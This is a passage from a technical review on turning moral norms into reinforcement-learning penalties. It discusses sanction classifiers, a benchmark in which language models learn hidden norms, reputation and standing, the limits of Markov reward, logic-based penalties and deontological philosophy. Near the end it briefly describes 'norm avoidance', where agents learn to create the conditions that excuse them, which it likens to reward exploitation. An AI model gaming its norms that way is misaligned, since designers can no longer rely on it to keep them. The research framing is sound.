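In the main experiments β was twice α. The agent loses intrinsic reward only for punishing what the group accepts, not for doing what the group disapproves of. It learns to comply because others fire at it. The first hit freezes it for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25. A designer could build an intrinsic penalty from the same classifier by applying it to the agent's own conduct and subtracting ξ from its reward whenever Ψ reached 0.5.

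One of the test games has sixteen agents that plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if the group settles on a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can recognise a free rider by its colour.

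Groups with the classifier settled on one colour more often than groups of ordinary learners and earned more reward, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. They fired about as often as the ordinary learners, so the improvement came from choosing different targets.

The norm the agents arrived at depended on chance. If they planted a lot of blue early on and fired at those who didn't, the classifiers learned the pattern, the intrinsic reward strengthened it, and the group ended up enforcing blue, which no agent prefers. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning instead of freezing them partway through training, the early gains faded, possibly because a norm everyone obeys produces no new examples of violations and the classifier stops recognising them. Tang and colleagues later ran the model in Coins, where both agents came to punish every action. The agents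 earned the intrinsic reward for agreeing with each other and never learned to collect coins.

A penalty learned from sanctions reflects what a group punishes, which can be useful even when nobody knows why the group punishes it. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) mention that some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when cooking maize. People generally cannot explain the custom, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal.

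Their experiment has the same structure. Agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat, but one type is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent begins to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay makes it difficult for a learner to tell which berry caused the loss. In some groups the poisonous type is taboo, and the game marks any agent that eats it. When an agent fires at a marked agent, the target loses 35 points and the punisher gains a net 15. An agent that fires at an unmarked one loses 20. The taboo adds a quick punishment to the delayed harm, and agents did better with it than without it.

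Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. This is a "silly rule", one with no direct effect on anyone's welfare. With this rule added, the agents learned to punish and comply faster and more stably, and they achieved better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. The additional rule probably helped by giving agents more violations from which to learn how punishment works.

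However, a learner that sees only marks and punishments cannot tell the two taboos apart. An intrinsic penalty built from these signals would be as large for eating a harmless berry as for eating a poisonous one. In this case the designers knew which rule was silly, but an agent that joins an existing group and learns its norms from sanctions does not, and it would learn an unfair norm as readily as a fair one.

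### Fifty hidden norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests how well agents can learn such norms as newcomers. The newcomer enters a simulated café with several other agents, all subject to an unstated norm. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. An agent that breaks the norm can still complete its move, but a red cross appears on it for one step, visible to all. The 50 norms, grouped into four families, are deliberately arbitrary so that a language model cannot rely on manners it picked up in training.

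| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5's joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag from the counter | 66.7% |
| Allocation | 11 | Sit in the area assigned to your shirt colour | 30.3% |

The newcomer has 200 steps to explore and watch. It then plays new episodes in which the shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm. Joint success means that it reaches both goals without a single violation. The reward at each step is:

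r = 10 × (goal reached) − 0.1 − 5 × (collision) − 20 × (violation)

The last term is a norm penalty with ξ = 20, added to a game reward. The two goals are worth 20 points together, so one violation cancels the reward for both.

Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven language models, with joint success of 55.3% in the café and 51.3% in layouts it had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% in the café and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%, while none of the four smaller open models got above 4%. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so the tasks were not the obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so obedience was not the obstacle either. The best human performance on each of 25 norms averaged 88%, which shows that newcomers can work out most of the norms, but it doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

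The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their stated beliefs about the norm improved less after they saw another agent marked, and hardly at all after they watched agents comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep its distance from agents of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule in 173 moves without being marked, but gave up the belief only when it was marked itself. A model that has to break a norm to discover it will do some harm in every new community it joins.

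Models also invented norms. Of the rules that Opus 5 stated at the end of its 200 steps, 43% had no basis in either the norm or its instructions. A designer who based penalties on these invented rules would punish the agent for harmless acts. Fine-tuning a small model on some norms raised its joint success on unfamiliar norms from the same family from 0% to only 13.7%.

The language models' instructions described the rewards, but the models were not trained on them. To see what training on the penalty does, Li and colleagues used deep Q-networks, which are Q-learners with neural networks. They trained a separate network for each norm for a million steps in the café, once with both penalties and once with neither. The table gives the café results for a simple network and for one with convolutional layers, which process the map as an image.

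| Network | Penalties | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Simple | −20 and −5 | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | None | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | −20 and −5 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

With the penalties, the simple network lost almost all of its task success and gained 1.3 percentage points of joint success. Both networks spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in roughly a fifth of the test episodes they only waited. Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions together, so the comparison does not show how much of the damage each one caused.

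An agent that stands still for a whole 100-step test loses 10 points. One that reaches both goals does better, ending slightly below zero if it breaks the norm once and well above zero if it never does. Agents probably learn to stand still early in training. Under the norm that allows movement only on even turns, an agent that chooses at random among four directions and waiting breaks the norm on up to 40% of its steps. It then loses up to 8 points per step on average, long before it has found a route to the first 10-point goal. Waiting loses only 0.1 points per step, so it soon looks like the best action.

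In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalised agent had only four states to learn about, and one of its two moves was never penalised. In the café, a network had to generalise from each violation to thousands of similar situations, and for some norms the relevant feature was hard to find. For instance, the networks received the time only as the fraction of the episode remaining, and would have had to work out from this whether a turn was odd or even. Although the environment detected every violation without error, the networks still learned mostly inaction from the penalty.

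Li and colleagues also tried adding 6 points to the reward for each step towards the current goal and subtracting 6 for each step away, while keeping both penalties. The simple network's task success rose from 10.7% to 39.0%, but its joint success rose only from 8.0% to 8.7%. The convolutional network's task success rose to 54.7%, while its joint success fell from 12.7% to 7.3%.

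## Norms with exceptions, conflicts and duties of repair

In the simulated café, a newcomer had one norm to learn, but moral norms usually come in groups and affect one another. One norm may suspend another, as a right to retaliate suspends the duty to cooperate. Two norms may require incompatible acts. Some norms, such as a duty to make amends, apply only to an agent that has already broken another norm. A penalty can encode these relations only if the agent's state contains the facts they depend on, which are often about past events.

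### When defection is justified

The penalty for defecting against a cooperator depends only on the previous round, so it cannot distinguish a victim that retaliates from an offender that takes turns defecting with its victim. Biologists and economists faced a similar problem when they tried to explain how reputations sustain cooperation.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring in 1998 to explain why people help strangers they will never meet again. A player's score rises by one when it helps someone and falls by one when it refuses, and players help only those whose score is high enough. In the simplest version, only a player's latest move counts. The penalty for defecting against a cooperator also depends only on the partner's latest move. Image scoring needs very little history, but it doesn't account for whom a player refused to help, so refusing a habitual defector lowers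 a player's score as much as refusing a reliable cooperator.

Standing, an idea from Robert Sugden's 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, takes the target into account. Everyone starts in good standing. In one common version, a player's standing then changes by these rules:

- A player that cooperates ends the round in good standing.
- A player in good standing that defects against a partner in bad standing keeps its good standing.
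- A player that defects in any other case ends the round in bad standing.

A designer could penalize the agent by ξ for every defection that leaves it in bad standing. The table gives each player's total discounted penalty under this rule and under the original one in the matches against tit for tat, with ξ = 5 and γ = 0.9.

| Player | Penalty based on partner's last move | Penalty based on standing |
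|---|---|---|
| Alternates between defecting and cooperating | 5 | 26.3 |
| Always defects | 9.5 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat partner of either | 0 | 0 |

The alternating agent is now penalized every time it exploits its partner. The partner's earlier defection no longer excuses the exploitation, because the partner was retaliating against a player in bad standing and so kept its own good standing. The agent that always defects is penalized in every round. To end the penalties, it would have to cooperate once while its partner retaliates, so the rules contain a duty of repair as well as a right to retaliate. They also limit the damage from accidental defection. If one of two cooperators defects by mistake, it cooperates in the next round while the other may retaliate, and both are then in good standing.

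No fixed number of past rounds is always enough to determine a player's standing. If two players have taken turns exploiting each other for a hundred rounds, the one that started it is the offender throughout, but the last fifty rounds look the same whoever started it. To track standing, the agent needs to store only one label for each player, good or bad, and update it after every round.

These labels are harder to keep track of in a large population. To judge whether one player was right to refuse another help, an observer has to know the second player's standing at the time, which depends on how that player had treated others. If two players disagree about who defected first, each can believe its own retaliation is justified.

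### What a Markov reward cannot express

Adding standing to the state lets a designer write a norm about the past as a penalty on a state and an action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied what a designer can express without such additions. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

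Under a norm of equal treatment, an agent that meets two defectors, one after the other, must either retaliate against both or forgive both. Let c₁ and d₁ be the rewards for cooperating and defecting at the first meeting, and c₂ and d₂ those at the second, after discounting.

| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Forgives both | c₁ + c₂ |
| Retaliates against both | d₁ + d₂ |
| Forgives only the first | c₁ + d₂ |
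| Forgives only the second | d₁ + c₂ |

The two permitted totals add up to c₁ + c₂ + d₁ + d₂, and so do the two forbidden ones, so no choice of numbers can make both permitted totals higher than both forbidden ones. Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, in which an agent has to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They also describe an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

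Summing rewards also makes it hard to encode a norm that forbids only a combination of acts. Suppose the agent meets two people in need and may help either or both, but must not abandon both. If the designer gives the three acceptable policies equal totals, abandoning both gets that total too. The designer can rank the forbidden policy last by giving a point for each person helped, but the agent then has a reason to help both, which the norm does not require. Abel and colleagues distinguish a standard that makes all acceptable policies equally good from a looser one that only makes them better than the rest.

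Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether each set had a suitable reward. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had none.

Memory removes the obstacle in the example of the two defectors, because if the state at the second meeting records what the agent did at the first, the designer can penalize the agent by ξ for treating the second defector differently. Abel and colleagues left rewards that depend on history to later work, and warned that learning becomes harder as the history grows. A reward machine avoids storing the whole history. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes it as having a finite number of internal states, moving between them as events occur, and using its current state to determine the reward. *RM-VLM* (2026) notes that such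 a reward becomes Markov again once the agent also observes the machine's state. The two standing labels form a reward machine with four states.

A finite-state machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot enforce a norm that requires one good deed for every past defection if the number of defections is unbounded. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines with memory that can count.

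### Ranking the ways of failing

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard that requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. They prove that, under this requirement, a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a fixed weighted sum, so it cannot give a norm strict priority over the game payoff except in trivial cases.

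The difference appears among imperfect policies. Suppose a partner in Leibo and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates at random half the time, and the agent loses 40 points for each violation. One policy always cooperates. Another always defects after a defection, as the norm permits, but also defects after 1% of the partner's cooperative moves, which the norm forbids. The second policy breaks the norm in 0.5% of rounds, so it loses an average of 0.2 points per round in penalties, but it earns 0.505 points more per round from the game. The weighted sum therefore ranks it above the first, which never breaks the norm. A larger penalty would reverse this ranking, but a policy that broke the norm rarely enough would still rank above the first.

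This does not contradict Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' proof that a large enough weight exists, because that proof concerns only the best policy. Under the best policy here, the agent defends itself and never exploits, and both methods rank that policy first. Skalse and Abate also show that for any policy that picks one action in each state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. Such a reward can therefore express any norm that prescribes one action in every state. The limits matter when a norm leaves a choice, makes one choice depend on another, or ranks one failure as worse than another.

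Skalse and Abate identify another kind of task that ordinary rewards handle badly, in which an agent must always remain able to do something, such as return to where it started. A moral counterpart would be a duty never to become unable to keep a promise. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which the agent can still keep the promise and penalise entering any other. But apart from trivial cases, no single reward expresses such a duty in every environment, because what remains possible depends on how the environment works.

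### A theorem prover that decides when to penalise

Many norms don't raise these difficulties, but still take some reasoning to apply. In Neufeld's example of a traffic code, a driver must not proceed at a red light, but may turn right if it is safe. To apply the permission, a program needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a definition of safety, which might class moving within a metre of another object as unsafe.

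Neufeld wrote such codes in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition in which a conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. At each training step, a program translates the agent's situation and the norms into logical statements, and a theorem prover checks whether they imply that the agent's action is forbidden. If they do, the agent receives a fixed negative reward. Otherwise, it receives 0.

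In the Pac-Man experiment, the code required Pac-Man to be benevolent at all times. It also said that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The code did not mention a ban on eating ghosts, but the prover derived one from these statements. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply, and the proof applies to any code of this form.

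Neufeld then added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost. The prover stopped reporting violations, and the trained agents went back to eating an average of 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the agent without norms. An exception should work this way, removing the penalty without rewarding the permitted act.

The exception failed at first in a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange one. The prover correctly allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, yet the agent avoided both. It estimated values from features, one of which counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour, and an agent cannot learn an exception that depends on a fact it cannot perceive. After Neufeld gave the agent a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

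### Where a yes-or-no verdict falls short

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a puzzle about duties in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. He clearly should not tell them he is coming, but in early deontic logics these four statements either contradicted one another or included one that was redundant. The third duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises only because another duty has been broken.

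A designer could penalize the man 5 points for staying at home and 1 point for making the wrong choice about the message. His total penalty is then 0 if he goes and tells them he is coming, 1 if he goes unannounced, 5 if he stays at home and says nothing, and 6 if he stays at home after falsely promising to come. This order seems right, but it requires memory. If he first decides whether to go, and the state in which he decides about the message does not record that decision, telling them would need a higher reward than silence to satisfy one duty and a lower reward than silence to satisfy the other.

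Neufeld's method can fail to apply a duty of repair even when everything happens in one step. Suppose an agent can take only one of three actions: keep an appointment, send an apology, or do nothing. It ought to keep the appointment, and if it doesn't, it ought to apologise. The statements given to the prover describe the situation before the agent acts. They don't include the fact that the agent is missing the appointment, so the duty to apologise never applies.

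Adding the chosen action to the statements solves only this part of the problem. The agent can take only one action at a time, so the duty to keep the appointment implies that the other two are forbidden. Neufeld treats this limit as a strict rule, which defeats the weaker rule requiring an apology. Apologising therefore incurs the same penalty as doing nothing, and the agent has no reason to apologise.

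The problem in this case is that the prover returns only "forbidden" or "not forbidden", and the penalty has a single size. Markov rewards could rank the actions correctly without any memory, for example with 0 for keeping the appointment, −3 for apologising and −5 for doing nothing. Neufeld suggests grading the penalty by how much of the code an action violates.

A similar loss occurs when norms conflict. If one norm requires an act, another forbids it and the first has priority, the prover treats the act as fully compliant. Neufeld considers this right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to take a dying child to hospital. But an agent may also cause the conflict itself, for instance by making two incompatible promises. A designer might then want to penalise the agent for whichever promise it breaks, so that it learns not to make both. The prover does not distinguish between these cases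 because it evaluates only the present situation, not how the agent got there.

### A separate penalty for each norm

Later work gave each norm its own penalty and memory. It builds on the restraining bolt, a method named after a science-fiction device and described in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018). In this method, an authority describes the behaviour it wants in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "A never happens" or "B happens before C". The agent earns extra reward for satisfying the description while it pursues its own goal.

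The use of temporal logic to express norms is disputed. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) uses a paradox involving permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations to argue that describing what an agent will do differs from describing what it ought to do. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) accept that no temporal formula means "ought". They use formulas only to describe violations, and attach a penalty to each violation.

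They also show why a designer should penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. In their example, a travelling merchant must not cut wood. It gets 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it delivers to market. Suppose it also earned r points for every step in which it did not break the norm. At a discount factor of 0.9, r would have to exceed 103.1 to stop the merchant from cutting wood. But r would also have to be below 60.0, because otherwise the merchant would do better to stay in a dangerous area, repeatedly failing to escape from bandits and collecting r points each time for not cutting wood. No value of r meets both conditions. A penalty for cutting wood must also exceed 103.1, but with a penalty the merchant gains nothing by staying with the bandits.

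For each norm, the program turns the description of a violation into a small state machine, similar to a reward machine, and adds the machine's state to the agent's state. When the machine detects a violation, the agent receives that norm's penalty and the machine resets.

Neufeld and colleagues tested a contrary-to-duty obligation on the merchant. The merchant had to keep out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attacked it in one, it had to hand over its goods instead of fighting or fleeing. The penalty was 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods. They arranged the map so that the merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area. The trained merchant entered it, handed over its goods, and then went around the second. Without the reset, the penalty for the first violation would have continued whether or not the merchant entered the second area, so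 it would have had no reason to avoid it.

The duty to stay out comes first morally, but its penalty is only a twenty-fourth of the other duty's, so the size of a penalty doesn't show how important the norm is. The researchers found the penalties by trial and error, and each had to outweigh what the merchant gained by breaking that norm. The merchant loses much more by giving up all its goods than by taking a detour.

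An exception works by cancelling the norm's penalty with an equal reward. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood, but also earned 100 if it was carrying none, for a total of 0. It cut wood once and then stopped.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaced trial and error with an algorithm that computes the penalties. The agent keeps separate value estimates for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0 without retraining the agent. If every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, a single policy can minimize violations of every norm. If the norms conflict, such a policy may not exist, and the designer has to rank the norms. The algorithm needs substantial computing resources even for small problems, and finding the weights for two norms took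 up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

### Conflicting norms in a larger game

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) used the separate penalties with neural networks in a larger Pac-Man maze with two ghosts. One norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reached 100, while a lower-priority norm forbade eating ghosts at all. A contrary-to-duty obligation required Pac-Man to pause for a turn after eating one. Under all three norms, an agent does best by eating exactly one ghost early in the game and then pausing.

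To find suitable penalties, the researchers trained agents with 100 combinations and scored the results. The table gives the average number of violations per game for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard deep-learning method.

| Norms used in training | Did not eat a ghost in time | Ate a ghost | Did not pause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 3.644 | 3.388 |
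| Eat one early; eat none | 0.036 | 1.032 | not in force |
| All three | 0.033 | 1.099 | 0.003 |

With all three norms, the agents came close to the ideal of 0, 1 and 0. They ate about one ghost per game, as the conflict required, and almost always paused afterwards. A penalty for each norm can therefore teach a network to settle a conflict and to carry out a simple duty after a violation.

The result depended on the learning method. Deep Q-networks trained on the two conflicting norms won only 18% of games and failed to eat a ghost in time in 41%. Agents trained on images of the game instead of a list of its features learned no good policies for the conflicting norms. The researchers attribute this to the delay between a missed chance to eat a ghost and the penalty at 100 points. The delayed penalty is hard to learn from when eating a ghost brings an immediate one.

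Neufeld and colleagues also gave up strict priority between norms. If avoiding collisions always came first, a self-driving car would stay in the garage, since every journey carries some risk. In Neufeld's earlier experiments, a Pac-Man agent that put its norm strictly first likewise stayed at its starting point in the larger maze. The 2026 study instead scores policies so that a large improvement on a minor norm can make up for a slight worsening on a major one. When the researchers moved the score closer to strict priority, agents broke the major norm only a little less often and the minor one much more often.

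This is a sensible way to handle unavoidable risk, but the designer who chooses the score has to decide how many broken minor norms equal one broken major norm, a decision that strict priority would have avoided.

### Norms as constraints and arguments

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) keep the norm out of the reward. Their example is a home-care robot that has to help someone take medicine, shower and have breakfast as quickly as possible. By custom, breakfast follows the shower on most days, and medicine follows breakfast except on fasting days. The person is also allowed to linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas think it is risky to turn this mix of duties and permissions into numbers.

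In this method, the reward describes only the robot's task. A logical formula states the norm, including how likely the robot must be to satisfy it. The algorithm improves the policy only within the set that satisfies the formula, so it cannot trade a violation of the formula for more reward. But the algorithm may find only a local optimum, and it does not yet handle conflicts between norms. Because a policy either satisfies the formula or does not, the method does not by itself rank failures by severity. The designer would have to write any duty of repair into the formula.

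All of these methods need someone to write down the exceptions in advance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, instead uses a group of programs that supply arguments for and against applying a norm in the present situation. Each program represents a party with an interest in the agent's conduct, such as its user, its manufacturer or the police. The programs also supply counterarguments that defeat other arguments. The outcome determines whether the agent has committed a violation. Another algorithm extracts such arguments from data, so designers don't have to write them all by hand.

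Exceptions also give agents a new way to cheat, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent may learn to bring about the circumstances that excuse it, much as other agents learn to exploit flaws in a reward. For example, the merchant that may cut wood only while carrying none could throw its wood away and cut more. It would lose points in that game, but it would not violate the norm.

The alternating agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma similarly avoids further penalties by provoking its tit-for-tat partner to retaliate. Basing the penalty on standing prevents the agent from avoiding penalties this way.

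## Adding up violations, and the place of intentions

A trigger based on standing determines which acts count as violations. The learner then adds up the penalties and looks for the policy with the smallest total. Many philosophers, however, think a person bound by a duty should refuse to break it even if breaking it once would lower the total. Whether the agent would also refuse depends on whose violations count toward the total and when they happen.

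### Whose violations count

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights act as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of someone who can stop a killer from murdering three people only by murdering a fourth. On Nozick's view, this person must not do it, even though it would mean fewer murders. Nozick contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which everyone should minimise violations, whoever commits them.

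A designer can build either view into a reward. Suppose an agent's partner has just cooperated, and defecting against that partner would stop two other players from exploiting theirs in the same round.

| What the reward penalises | Defect | Cooperate | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own violations, 5 each | −5 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Everyone's violations, 5 each | −5 | −10 | Defect |
| Others' violations, 5 each; agent's own, 2,500 each | −2,500 | −10 | Cooperate |

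The penalty that Tennant and colleagues used covers only the agent's own acts, so it works as a side constraint, giving the agent no reason to commit a violation in order to prevent violations by other players. But the agent would also have no reason to prevent those violations by permitted means, because they don't affect its reward.

A penalty that counts everyone's violations but gives the agent's own much more weight would supply that reason. Portmore's *Consequentialism* describes a moral theory of this kind, which gives the harm a person does by infringing a constraint 500 times its usual weight. Other things being equal, the theory forbids a murder that would prevent up to 500 comparable murders by others. With any finite weight, preventing enough violations by others would still justify one by the agent.

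### One violation now or two later

The total also includes the agent's own future violations. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent can always cooperate and so never has to break the norm. It becomes a problem when keeping a norm now makes later violations unavoidable.

Suppose an agent loses 5 points for each broken promise. It has promised to lend its bicycle to a neighbour today and to visit friends tomorrow and the day after, but it needs the bicycle for both visits. With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalties are as follows.

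| Choice | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bicycle | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Lend the bicycle | 0 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 8.55 |

The agent therefore breaks today's promise so that it can keep the other two. It does this whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.62, because γ + γ² then exceeds 1.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person may violate a constraint to minimise her own violations. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, asks whether someone may kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. A rule against committing killings oneself doesn't settle this, since all the killings would be hers. Johnson rejects such minimising and proposes constraints that are relative to the time of acting as well as to the agent. *Constraints You and Your Victims* (2023) also rejects it, based on the agent's relation to each would-be victim.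 *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* (Côté, 2021) instead argues that widely accepted requirements of consistent choice create a duty to commit the smaller number of violations.

The discounted total matches neither view. Suppose the two visits are both due in ten days. The discounted penalty is then 5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.74 points for each broken promise, or 3.49 for both, so the agent lends the bicycle and later breaks two promises. Someone who minimised violations would keep the bicycle whether the visits were near or far away, and someone who respected a side constraint would lend it either way. The agent keeps it when the visits are near and lends it when they are far away, although the number of broken promises is the same.

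Setting γ to 0 removes the trade, because the agent then ignores later penalties, but it also removes all foresight. Making a promise carries no penalty, so an agent with γ = 0 might promise the same bicycle to five people and discover the conflict only when the promises come due.

A small positive discount factor does better in principle. If the agent can commit at most one violation per day, the penalties for a violation on every future day would total 5γ/(1 − γ), which is less than the 5 points for one violation today whenever γ is below one half. With γ = 0.4, the total is 3.33. The agent would never break a promise today to avoid breaking others later, but it would still consider later violations when choosing between options that break no promise today. However, a violation ten days away would carry a penalty of only 0.0005 points, which a learner with noisy estimates could hardly detect.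 The agent could also still trade one violation today for fewer later if several can fall on the same day, since the penalties for three tomorrow would total 6. And if the same sum included game payoffs, the agent would become short-sighted about those too. A lexicographic learner avoids this short-sightedness about payoffs because it can use a different discount factor in each of its tables. A constrained learner that limits expected violations could still make the trade, since it also adds violations up over time.

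### Can every duty be written as a ranking of outcomes?

Encoding a duty as a reward resembles what philosophers call consequentialising. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Consequentialising another moral theory means ranking outcomes so that the available act with the best outcome is always the one that is right under that theory.

Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, proposed treating whatever is relevant about an act under a moral theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome. An intrinsic penalty treats norm violations the same way.

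A side constraint needs a ranking that differs from one agent to another. In *Relativized Rankings*, Hammerton (2020) explains that, for each person, an outcome in which she kills is worse relative to her than one in which any number of other people kill. Each person's own ranking therefore favors not killing. Rankings can also be relative to a time, so that the violation a person would commit now ranks as worse than those she would commit later. In a multi-agent system, the designer already gives each agent its own reward, so agent-relative rankings require nothing new.

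Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that such rankings leave consequentialism behind. He takes its central claim to be that everyone ought to maximise one thing, the good. Suppose that in one world only you violate a right, and in another only I do. A theory of side constraints tells me to choose the first and you to choose the second, so no single ranking of worlds can guide us both.

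A consequentialist might reply that we do share a ranking, but that it ranks pairs consisting of a world and a person. Brown answers that many such rankings would fit the theory equally well, because no choice depends on how my position in one world compares with yours in another. He concludes that such a theory gives each of us a different thing to maximise.

Brown's argument bears on whether consequentialism has any content, but it is no obstacle to a designer. Many different rewards can make the same policy optimal, and the designer needs only one of them for each agent. In *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, Howard disputes Brown's conclusion and proposes a form of consequentialism in which value is the same for everyone and constraints still hold.

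Two other limits that Brown identifies do carry over to rewards. Some theories allow moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has a top, so it always makes at least one of them right. Similarly, an agent that has to break one of two promises still has an optimal move. Its total of −5 shows that it broke a norm, but only because the designer gave innocent conduct a value of exactly 0. If the designer added 5 points to the reward in every round, the agent would behave the same way, but its total would no longer show the violation.

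The other limit concerns theories in which an act's rightness depends on the alternatives. Brown's example is a theory that permits any outcome with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the options have 120, 100 and 80 units, the theory permits the first two and forbids the one with 80. If the options have 100, 80 and 60 units instead, it permits the one with 80, even though the one with 100 is available. No fixed ranking of the outcomes gives both verdicts. A reward can give both only if the agent's state records which options are available.

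### Infinite penalties and small risks

Hammerton's ranking makes the constraint absolute, since no number of killings by others would justify committing one. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* expresses an absolute ban on lying similarly, by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to its own lies. The equivalent for a learning agent would be an infinite ξ.

Q-learning cannot handle an infinite penalty. A single violation would lower the estimated value of that move to minus infinity, and the next update to that estimate would require subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined. An agent forced to break at least one promise would also have no reason to break only one, because the total penalty would be infinite either way.

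An infinite penalty ξ also causes a problem that does not depend on the algorithm. Suppose an agent has seen its partner defect, but there is a 1% chance that it misread the move and the partner cooperated. With ξ = 5, defecting in reply carries an expected penalty of 0.05, far less than the 1 point the agent gains by defending itself. With an infinite ξ, any chance of a violation makes the expected penalty infinite, so the agent would never retaliate, even though the norm allows it.

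Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for absolute prohibitions. In their example, as *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) describes it, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows whether the skier is acting on purpose. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, how sure must the rescuer be that the skier is guilty?

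*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) examines three ways an absolute prohibition could handle risk and finds all of them unsatisfactory. If no risk is acceptable, a ban on punishing the innocent would rule out all criminal punishment, since no court is ever completely certain. If the ban applies only when guilt or innocence is certain, it almost never applies. The third option is a threshold, such as a 5% chance that the person is innocent. But suppose two skiers are each about to start a separate avalanche, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Under the threshold, a rescuer may shoot either one. Shooting both carries a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person, so the rescuer may not do both, although each shot is permissible whether or not the other is fired.

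Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutist theories can give enough guidance under risk if they ignore small enough chances of a violation, but such a cut-off has to account for the case of the two skiers. One possible defence is that risks to different people should not be added together, because neither skier's risk of wrongful death rises when the rescuer also shoots at the other.

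A finite penalty avoids the paradox because expected penalties add up the same way gains do. If two independent acts are each worth their risk, then doing both is too. But a large enough gain can then justify any act, which an absolute prohibition was meant to prevent.

Huemer also considers limiting the prohibition to intentional harm. A bomber pilot cannot be certain that no civilians will die, but may be certain of not intending their deaths. Huemer replies that people might have unconscious intentions, and that the uncertainty remains when someone intends to harm a person who may be innocent. A Q-learner could not use this distinction anyway, because its estimate for a move does not separate intended results from side effects.

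### Kindness depends on the alternatives

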